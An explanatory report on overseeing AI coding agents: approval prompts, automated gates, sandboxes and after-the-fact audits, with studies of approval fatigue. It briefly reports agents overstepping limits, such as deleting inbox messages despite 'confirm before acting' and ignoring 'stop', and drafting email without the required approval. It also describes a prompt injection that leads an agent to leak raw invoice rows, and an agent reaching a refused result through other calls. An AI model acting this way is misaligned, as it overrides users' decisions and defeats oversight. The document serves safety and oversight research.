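# Recording AI coding agents and auditing them afterwards, as an alternative to approval prompts

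## How coding agents act, ask permission and leave a record

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by choosing and carrying out actions in a loop. It searches a codebase, edits files, runs commands and reaches outside services, whereas earlier coding assistants only suggested text for a programmer to accept. Because some of these actions can destroy work or send private data out of a company, many products show the user an approval prompt, a request to accept or refuse an action before it runs. A long session can bring many prompts, and people tend to give each one less attention as the number grows, which is called approval fatigue. One proposed remedy is to let the agent work and keep a session record, an ordered account of instructions, model output, actions, results, approvals and file changes. People or models then examine the record after the actions have run, in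 a post-hoc audit. Vendors have meanwhile moved towards an automated gate, a program (usually a second model) that allows or blocks each action before it runs.

### The loop, and a task of eight calls

The language model in a coding agent only produces text, so a host program runs commands and changes files for it. The developer types an instruction, which the host program sends to the model along with a list of available tools. The model's output may contain a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and what to do with it, such as a shell command to run or a file to change. The host program carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, whose next output may contain another call. The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no call in it.

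Permission settings take effect after the model outputs a tool call and before the host program executes it. At that point, the host program can run the call, refuse it, pass it to a gate, or wait for the developer. The session can continue after a refusal. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the gate blocks a call in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the model receives a tool result with an instruction to find a safer path.

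Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test that concerns dates, then commit the fix and push it to the remote repository. The table below shows how three settings would handle eight calls the agent might make, based on the rules in Anthropic's *permission modes* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual page for its agent, Codex. Claude Code's Manual mode relies on prompts, and its auto mode relies on a gate. Codex's Auto preset runs commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and shows a prompt when a call needs to go outside it.

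| Tool call | Claude Code, Manual mode | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto preset | What a full session record gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the test's name | runs | runs | runs | the query and the matches |
| 2. Read the test file | runs | runs | runs | the text the model received |
| 3. Run the failing test | prompt | gate | runs | the command and the error |
| 4. Read the function under test | runs | runs | runs | the text the model received |
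| 5. Download a library's release notes with a shell command | prompt | gate | prompt | the address and the page |
| 6. Edit the function | prompt | runs | runs | the old and new lines |
| 7. Run the whole test suite | prompt | gate | runs | the command and the results |
| 8. Commit the fix and push the branch | prompt | gate | prompt | the command and the server's reply |

In manual mode, the developer sees five prompts for one small repair. An allow rule, which lets a class of tool calls run without a prompt, would remove two of them if it covered the test command. In auto mode, the developer would probably see none, because the gate's default rules permit read-only web requests and pushes to the repository in use, provided the push contains no secrets. Codex would stop twice. Call 8 needs the network and also writes to the project's version-control directory, which the sandbox keeps read-only.

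Call 6 is an edit inside the project, so it passes the gate without a check. Anthropic exempts these edits because version control lets people review them later. The product therefore already relies on review after the fact for this kind of action.

The record of the session depends on the product and its settings. Claude Code saves transcripts as files on the user's machine. OpenAI offers an export of Codex events, which is off by default. It covers tool results and each approval decision, including whether the decision came from the user or from the configuration. Once enabled, the export includes the length of the developer's instruction but omits its text by default. An auditor with only this export could see that someone approved the push in call 8 but could not check whether anyone had requested it.

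### What the settings allow

Claude Code has six permission modes. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Manual mode lets the agent do little without asking except read files. The acceptEdits mode also allows file edits and common filesystem commands, for developers who would rather review changes afterwards in their editor. Plan mode lets the agent investigate but normally blocks edits until the developer approves a written plan. The dontAsk mode, meant for automated pipelines, refuses any call that would otherwise prompt the developer. In auto mode, the gate approves or blocks actions, and prompts return if it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session.

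The sixth is bypassPermissions. It is a bypass mode, the general term for a setting that turns approval prompts off. A few things still stop the agent, including a command to delete the user's home directory. In a terminal, the prompt for such a deletion shows a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers in that time, Claude Code refuses the command and the session continues. Anthropic tells users to use this mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host machine.

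Developers can add their own rules to any mode. A deny rule blocks matching calls in every mode, including bypass mode. An instruction typed into the conversation is less reliable. If the developer in the example writes "don't push", the gate treats that as a reason to block call 8. But the gate rereads the instruction from the transcript at each check, so it can lose the instruction when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space.

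Claude Code's default mode changed during 2026, and most people who install it today have to change the mode if they want to be asked before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the gate as a research preview on 24 March, when the default still required approval for every file write and shell command. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change, giving as one reason that users approve 97% of permission prompts. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode from 14 August. An update of 22 October extended the default to most other Claude apps on those plans from the following week. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions have started in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law. Interactive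 sessions in those organisations start in Manual mode, as do scripted runs with no mode set.

In Codex, the sandbox mode controls what the agent can do and the approval policy controls when it must ask, two things that Claude Code's modes partly combine. OpenAI lists three common approval policies. Under "untrusted", Codex prompts before any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it prompts when a call needs to cross the sandbox boundary, and under "never", it doesn't prompt at all. A developer can therefore turn off every prompt and keep the sandbox. Removing both takes a separate flag, nicknamed "yolo", which OpenAI advises against. For exceptions, OpenAI provides rules that allow certain commands, forbid them or require a prompt, based on how the command begins.

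As of June 2026, OpenAI recommended the Auto preset for folders under version control and read-only access for other folders. Approval requests went to the user by default, or to a second agent if the user chose auto-review. This reviewer covers fewer actions than Claude Code's gate, because OpenAI does not run it on actions the sandbox already permits. OpenAI's argument for a separate reviewer is that training the main agent to finish the task pressures it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

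A third product, Claude Cowork, is Anthropic's agent for work on a desktop computer. Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington tried it in late May and early June 2026, before the October change of default. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), they report that it asked for permission to read or delete files in a folder, and that they found no way to withdraw that permission inside the app. A new session started without the permission, but an old session reopened from the app's history still had it.

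### The choice left to users

That comparison covered five commercial agents: Cowork, Codex, the Claude chatbot, and the chat and agent modes of OpenAI's ChatGPT. For each, the researchers set up a clean account or machine, granted a few permissions where the product offered any, gave the agent tasks under each available setting, and then tested whether revoking access worked. Four of the five products relied on approval prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permissions to set and opened Gmail freely.

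The most troubling result came from the Claude chatbot, which created an email draft without asking, even though a permission was set to "Needs approval". The call was tagged in the log as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A user with this setting believes the agent will ask before using the mailbox, but it may not.

Michael and Roesner conclude that users must often choose between frequent prompts and a model reviewer they can barely inspect or control. They also surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, most of them academic, and found that the designers had different priorities. Twelve systems try to spare users the work of writing a policy. Eleven state policies in a formal language, and twelve enforce them deterministically, so the same call always gets the same answer. None does all three, and only six clearly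 let users change or revoke a permission later, though most of the commercial products do.

The comparison covers two companies and closed-source software that changes monthly, and it predates August, when Claude Code's default switched from prompts to the model reviewer. The finding that the alternatives cluster at two extremes has still held up. The classification also leaves out reading a record afterwards, even though developers put much of their effort into it. It sorts systems only by how users state a policy, how the software derives its internal version, and how it enforces that version while the agent runs.

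### How developers oversee agents

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents professionally. Their paper, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), groups the developers' accounts into four forms of oversight.

Control in advance means setting limits before handing over a task, such as a list of things the agent may never delete or a file of standing instructions in the repository. Some of the interviewed developers spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the defaults. Planning together means drafting a plan with the agent and splitting the work into pieces small enough to test separately. Watching live means reading logs or reasoning as the agent works and stopping it when something looks wrong. The developers rarely did this, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Review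 afterwards, which they discussed most, means reading the changed lines, running tests, or asking another model to judge the result.

Allow and deny rules are a form of control in advance, since the developer decides once for many calls. An approval prompt is closest to watching live because it concerns a single step and arrives mid-task, but the host program chooses the moment and pauses the work until someone answers. Several times an hour, then, approval prompts require the kind of attention that these developers were least inclined to give.

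A post-hoc audit covers more than the reviews most of the interviewees described. They looked mainly at the finished code, and they took shortcuts. Several assumed the agent's plan accurately described what it had done, and others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that only the end result mattered, but an audit examines the steps that led to it. In the date-test example, a reviewer who reads only the changed lines sees the result of call 6 but not what call 5 downloaded or where call 8 sent the code.

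The sample is narrow, since twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers acknowledge that the division by time partly reflects their questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run. Dhanorkar and colleagues also suspect that live watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. In a newer study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They also found that people set limits beforehand, followed execution and reviewed the outcome. How closely people looked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time available and the consequences of a mistake.

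*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) adapts an older model of how people supervise automated machinery and includes a waiting stage that the fourfold scheme leaves out. During this stage, some developers supervise a different agent and others turn to unrelated activities. A prompt that appears then interrupts them, and they must recall what the first agent was doing before they can judge whether its next command makes sense.

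The amount of work to review has also grown. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites interviews by Lyu and colleagues in which one practitioner said a week's commits came to a few hundred lines before coding agents and 10,000 to 20,000 after. Another described a backlog of changes because agents wrote code faster than people could review it. Nobody reads all of that closely, so time spent on approval prompts leaves less time for reviewing the record. Those who favour prompts and those who favour later audits disagree about whether that limited attention does more good before an action runs, when a refusal can still prevent it, or afterwards, when the reviewer can see what it did.

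## The case for asking a person before risky actions

An approval prompt lets a person refuse an action before it runs. This matters most when nobody can undo the damage, such as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database. Anthropic stopped using prompts as the default in Claude Code, but it still advises developers to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

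Asking a person first works only if the prompt comes from the host program. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recalls a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text that the model could fail to follow. If a host program had held each deletion until she answered, no message would have been deleted without her approval.

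Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people have to judge an agent's actions while it runs. Testers cannot list every sequence of actions in advance, because developers build agents to choose their own steps. People who review only the output also miss errors, though this is a weaker objection to auditing an agent's recorded actions than to reading only the finished code.

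The person who receives the prompt also knows what the task was for. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent had stayed within its permissions, so a rule about folders would not have caught the mistake. An automated gate can compare a tool call with the instructions the developer typed, but the developer also knows what those instructions left out.

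Finally, an explicit decision makes it clear who is responsible. When a developer accepts a push to a company's repository, the session record can show who allowed it. If a gate allows the same push, the developer who chose the mode, the company that set the policy and the vendor that built the gate can each blame the others. But an approval is only worth recording if the person had a fair chance to judge the action. Otherwise, it shows little more than whom to blame. Mitchell and colleagues object that vendors and policymakers tell users to double-check an agent's work while giving them almost no means to do it well.

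### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues give the most detailed account of how people who use coding agents handle these requests. They interviewed people between June and August 2026, then based the survey on the answers that recurred. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 continued to the questions about permissions, and the percentages below are of those 107.

Nearly half of respondents (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. Some look at one part of the request, such as the file it names (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). These answers overlap. Most check more closely when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) or when it is unexpected (63.6%). Some (22.4%) refuse to give blanket permission and want to be asked each time. However, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

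If these answers are accurate, many practitioners use approval prompts sensibly, saving their attention for requests that could do damage. Their willingness to grant a request also depends on how much damage it could do.

| Attitude | Request or circumstance | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant | Controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
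| More likely to grant | Clearly limited access | 81.3% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | Action that does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant | Root or sudo access, which gives control of the whole machine | 56.1% |
| Would never grant | Deletion | 23.4% |

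The "never" answers are a fairly weak argument for prompts. Someone who would always refuse sudo access doesn't need to be asked about it, because a deny rule can refuse it every time. Sensitive data is harder to cover with a rule, since a file's name may not reveal what is in it. The argument for a prompt is strongest for deletion. Most respondents are wary of it, but fewer than a quarter rule it out, so the answer depends on the file and the reason. One interviewee asks why the agent wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. The same person once received a request to delete the whole C drive, although the agent was running in a confined environment.

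All of these answers are self-reported, and the researchers had no interaction logs to check them against. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than the reported 33.6% have grown less careful. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions, and they cannot compare the answers by product or seniority. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command, which suggests that what people do could differ greatly from what they say.

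### Fewer questions, and questions about plans

Most defenders of human approval accept that people cannot give full attention to a prompt for every tool call. Some propose asking about plans instead. Anthropic's figures seem to support this, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may therefore object more often when the question is worth their time.

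The two rates are not directly comparable, however. Anthropic doesn't break down why users reject plans, and a developer might reject one for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design or an extra test. Most individual prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as the company says, so even careful readers would approve nearly all of them. A plan also gives people more to object to. If a plan has 16 steps and a developer has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the developer would reject about 39% of such plans (1 − 0.97^16) without reading each step any more carefully than an individual prompt. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, though some of the developers in the previous section assumed it would.

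A related proposal is to ask for confirmation at chosen points during the task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat choosing those points as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use agents that asked for confirmation only at the end. When the result looked wrong, participants usually searched from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Long gaps between confirmations lengthen the search and the repair, but each confirmation also takes time.

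Their model uses the probability that each step is correct and the time it takes to confirm, search for an error and redo work. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without an error about 35% of the time (0.9^10). For each possible gap between two confirmations, the model adds the time to confirm to the expected time for what follows. If every step was right, the task continues. Otherwise, the model includes the time to find the first error, correct it and repeat the work from there. The program starts at the last step and works backwards, choosing the confirmations that give the lowest expected total time.

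Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Most runs contained one planted error. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled confirmations, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with a single confirmation at the end. The scheduled confirmations cut the time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late errors. The scheduled version was preferred by 39 participants (81%).

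This supports asking during a task over asking only when it ends, but it doesn't show that a few well-placed questions work better than a prompt for every risky call, because nobody in the experiment used such prompts. The researchers also measured time, not harm prevented. They assume in their model that a person who checks a wrong result will recognise the problem and find its source, but participants in the first study failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 runs. They also assume that the agent can redo the work in a known number of seconds, which isn't possible when a file can't be restored. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require confirmation for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

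Standing rules also reduce the number of prompts, but they did worse in a test. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group was prompted only for the ten actions that a model had escalated, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

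The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the third group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that decided on every action. Members of the third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The experiment does not show why they approved so many. They nonetheless felt as much in control as the other participants.

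The second group's result is harder to reconcile with the case for fewer prompts. The model had identified every action that deserved a refusal and removed almost half of the prompts, yet people still approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. In this test, removing routine questions did not make people stricter about the rest. But the session was short and nothing real was at stake, so it is weak evidence about approval fatigue over a working day. Some of the unrequested actions also looked helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which large majorities in every group allowed.

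### Showing what the action would do

An approval prompt that shows one command can leave out the reason to refuse it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

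To find out what would help, the researchers showed each of 80 volunteers one of four versions of the prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Participants who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact details of the call approved 43.3%, and those who also saw the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier events approved 32.5%. The fourth version used the same facts to state the combined consequence, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and participants who saw it approved 24.2%.

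The advantage of the consequence statement over the plain log is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Most of the improvement came from information that a full session record already holds. Participants who saw this information were in effect auditing the session so far before deciding on the next action.

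The extra information also took time to read. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the consequence statement and 16.3 with the conventional prompt, so the five prompts in the date-test example would take nearly three minutes instead of less than a minute and a half. Prompts this detailed are therefore practical only if there are fewer of them. They also need to describe the consequences accurately, as they always did in the study. When the researchers tested the program that would write these descriptions, it detected 89.2% of violations, so a real prompt would sometimes fail to mention one. The participants, who saw an unsafe request every other time, may also have been more alert than a developer who rarely sees one.

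Salerno and colleagues would also have approval prompts show whether the action can be undone, and how. Requests for actions that are hard to reverse could then carry a stronger warning or need a second confirmation. The researchers also want developers to be able to refuse a whole approach, not just a single call. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex during a debugging session. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Refusing a request stops that call, but the agent may reach the same result with another call that needs no approval. Both proposals are based on what practitioners said, and the researchers tested neither.

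### Changing who approves

The developer at the keyboard usually wants the task finished and so has a reason to click "accept". Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose that approval should come from someone who does not benefit from it. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts for long-running work and an end to output targets that discourage scrutiny. The agent would have to wait for explicit verification before a consequential step, and the reviewer might have to write down a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could also plant known errors in the agent's work and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining.

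Separating the roles weakens one of the main arguments for prompts. An independent reviewer has less reason to approve an action without checking it, but also knows less about what the developer intended. A company could give the reviewer the original request and the session record, but the reviewer would then have more to read. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could use the results of planted errors to judge staff performance. Their position paper draws on research into other kinds of automation and reports no trial of these measures.

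They also do not insist on a prompt for each call. Among other options, they suggest batch review, in which the agent completes a unit of work and then shows all the changes together. Participants in an international exchange on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 similarly concluded that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. They recommended human decisions at set points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Live monitoring, batch review and help from other models would cover the rest. Singapore's own governance framework for agents lists four occasions for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set.

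The Singapore participants would also relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. A company would need to measure reliability by something other than approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if vendors train models on approvals from tired users, the models could learn to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to accept. A long run of approvals would then look like evidence that the agent needs less supervision, even though the reviewers had only stopped looking closely.

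## Do developers read approval prompts in long sessions?

Developers read some approval prompts, but probably not closely enough to catch most dangerous commands, and their reviewing gets worse as a session goes on. The best evidence is an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, in which 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary requests and only 143 refused it. Usage data and surveys are consistent with that result but are weaker evidence on their own.

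### How approving becomes the default

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the small repair to the date test produces five prompts. A developer who delegated ten such repairs in a day would answer 50 prompts, almost all for harmless commands such as rerunning the tests. Each prompt interrupts other work and takes some effort to judge.

Developers rarely gain anything from reading a prompt carefully. Hossain and colleagues measured a median of 16.3 seconds to answer a conventional prompt. If one prompt in 200 deserves a refusal, a developer answering at that speed would spend about 54 minutes on prompts for every refusal. Approving without reading takes a second or so and usually does no harm. When it does cause harm, the developer may not notice until much later, so they don't learn to read the next prompt. Refusing disrupts the work immediately, because the agent stops or has to try something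 else.

After enough repetitions, the developer recognises the look of the prompt and presses the key before reading the command. This is habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of fatigue from computer alerts among clinicians. One is cognitive overload, which comes from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, which, like habituation, comes from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Fewer prompts or a quieter moment would help an overloaded developer, but a desensitised one might approve even the first prompt of the day automatically.

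Some evidence from hospitals suggests that people pay less attention to alerts when they receive more of them. According to the review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, Slight and colleagues found that nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports. It also looked at only one period, so busier shifts could explain both the extra alerts and the lapses.

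There is far more data on browser warnings, and the results are more mixed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used measurements built into Firefox and Chrome to observe more than 25 million warnings. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection is secure, they continued past a third of Firefox's and 70.2% of Chrome's. The researchers, quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013), gave two possible reasons for the 70.2% figure: users were ignoring valid warnings, or Chrome was showing so many invalid ones that users grew tired of them. The lower rates are as important as the high one, because they show that people don't inevitably click through whatever appears.

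Browser warnings are only loosely comparable to coding agents' approval prompts, however. A browser shows a malware warning when a check finds something suspicious, whereas an agent asks for approval whenever a command belongs to a category that needs permission, even if nothing looks wrong. Refusing a command also holds up work the developer asked for, while someone who leaves a suspicious website can often find another. These differences suggest that people will give less attention to approval prompts than to malware warnings. But developers who look at the prompts might habituate more slowly, because approval prompts often contain a new command, while browser warnings stay much the same.

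### Approval rates and settings

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that developers have stopped reading. If five of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands, a developer who reads every prompt and refuses only those five approves 99.5%, and one who never looks approves 100%. An approval rate of 97% could come from a developer who refuses all five dangerous commands and 25 clumsy ones, or from one who refuses 30 clumsy commands and lets all five dangerous ones run. A researcher can't tell these two developers apart without also knowing which requests deserved a refusal. Anthropic nevertheless takes a high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

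The rise in the approval rate between March and August is also hard to interpret, so it is weak evidence that developers were paying less attention. Newer models may propose fewer bad commands, and some users moved to auto mode during those months, which changed who was still answering prompts. However, more users had also written allow rules. If those rules mainly removed routine requests, a larger share of the remaining prompts should have been worth refusing, and the approval rate should have fallen.

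Settings are more revealing, because they record a decision not to be asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The two kinds of rule give the agent almost the same freedom, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case 48% had given the agent nearly free use of the shell, or only of those with a rule, in which case about 24% of active users had. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

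In a quarter of sessions, hardly any prompts appear, so it makes little sense to ask how carefully the developer reads them. Some of these sessions may run in isolated environments, as Anthropic recommends, where turning prompts off is reasonable. The broad allow rules are more worrying, because a developer who approves "python" once to save time may not realise that the rule also covers a script the agent writes an hour later.

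*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users accept the risk of bypass mode because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In another 31 reports, the prompt itself was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to one.

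Prompts as bare as that one are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a preview of the changes or a plan would. Some developers may have stopped reading because they reasonably concluded that the prompts contained little useful information.

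A more favourable interpretation is that experienced developers pay attention differently. The Decoder reports that in a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Instead of approving each step, these users may be intervening when something looks wrong. Interrupting works when an agent has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a deletion can finish before anyone has read the command.

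### What developers say they skip

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who used coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. The survey asked how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review, and 130 of them (64%) said they did so often or very often for at least one type.

That headline figure makes the habit look more general than it is. The share of developers who often skip the check ranged from 21% for reading passwords, keys and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or connected services. For each type of action, most developers say they don't often skip the check, and they report skipping it least where the data are most sensitive. This agrees with what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues about saving their attention for risky requests. Even so, one developer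 in five often lets an agent read secrets without a close look, and a leaked key cannot be made secret again.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to approve actions any more carefully. Among the 105 developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. However, developers who inspected the changed lines were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. These included destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

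Developers who knew about the dangers of agents reported less careful review. Almost three quarters of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, that involved agents. Of these, 70% often skipped close review for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had joined the survey. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven types of action. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to check the remaining requests less.

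These results don't show that awareness makes people careless, since developers who follow security news may just be more willing to admit a bad habit. The answers are also self-reported, and the sample was not random. The offer of US$6 attracted many duplicate, automated and hurried responses, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions. Still, the pattern counts against the common defence that developers skim routine prompts but become careful when they understand the stakes.

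Only 41 of the 203 developers surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions. At least 89 of the 130 who often skipped close review therefore did not report doing so.

### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic's experiment avoids the main weakness of approval rates because the organisers knew which request testers should refuse. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the automated gate in auto mode.

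The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the gate blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the gate blocked 800 commands that testers allowed, and that testers refused six that the gate allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither stopped 110 (1,053 − 937 − 6).

| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
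| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had to pass both the gate and the tester, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the gate alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the gate missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had done as well on these as on the full set. The commands that the gate missed seem to have been harder for people as well, perhaps because they looked less alarming, which makes a human check less useful as a backup to the gate.

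The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the gate's rate stayed flat. Similarly, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds that as code reviewers gain experience, they approve more of the changes agents submit. Part of the decline in Anthropic's experiment could have another cause, though. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so unless Anthropic randomized when the dangerous command appeared, those who saw it late may have been less careful from the start.

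Fatigue during the session also explains only a small part of the result. If every tester had kept up the early refusal rate of 17%, they would have refused about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, and still approved 874. The testers may have been in the habit of approving commands from earlier work, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Shorter sessions or rest breaks wouldn't necessarily fix any of these problems.

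That last possibility is a serious objection to applying the figure elsewhere. The testers were not working on their own code and had no database to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and they had no deadline to rush them. It isn't clear whether they were more or less careful than developers at work overall. Even if those developers caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them.

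Giving each tester one planted command is less of a problem. It is enough to estimate the average to within about two percentage points, but it can't show whether a developer who spots one dangerous command becomes more alert to the next. The choice of commands matters more, because all of them were "clearly dangerous", whereas many real mistakes depend on what the user meant. In its March account of the gate, Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the gate had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Users know what they agreed to, so a person might add more than 0.6 points on actions of that kind. Anthropic also concedes there that the gate is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

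Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the gate or the testers refused during the test. A gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The company had an obvious interest in the outcome, and it published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepted on his blog the next day that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the gate would still have let through 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

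These objections make 13.6% an unreliable estimate of what a given developer would catch. They weaken the comparison with the gate less, because differences in motivation are unlikely to close a gap as large as 800 commands against six.

### Approving bad requests in a short session

People did much better in Yan's study, where those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, the group that set its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1. The gap between the rule-setting group and the model-review group, which saw only requests that a model had escalated, was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

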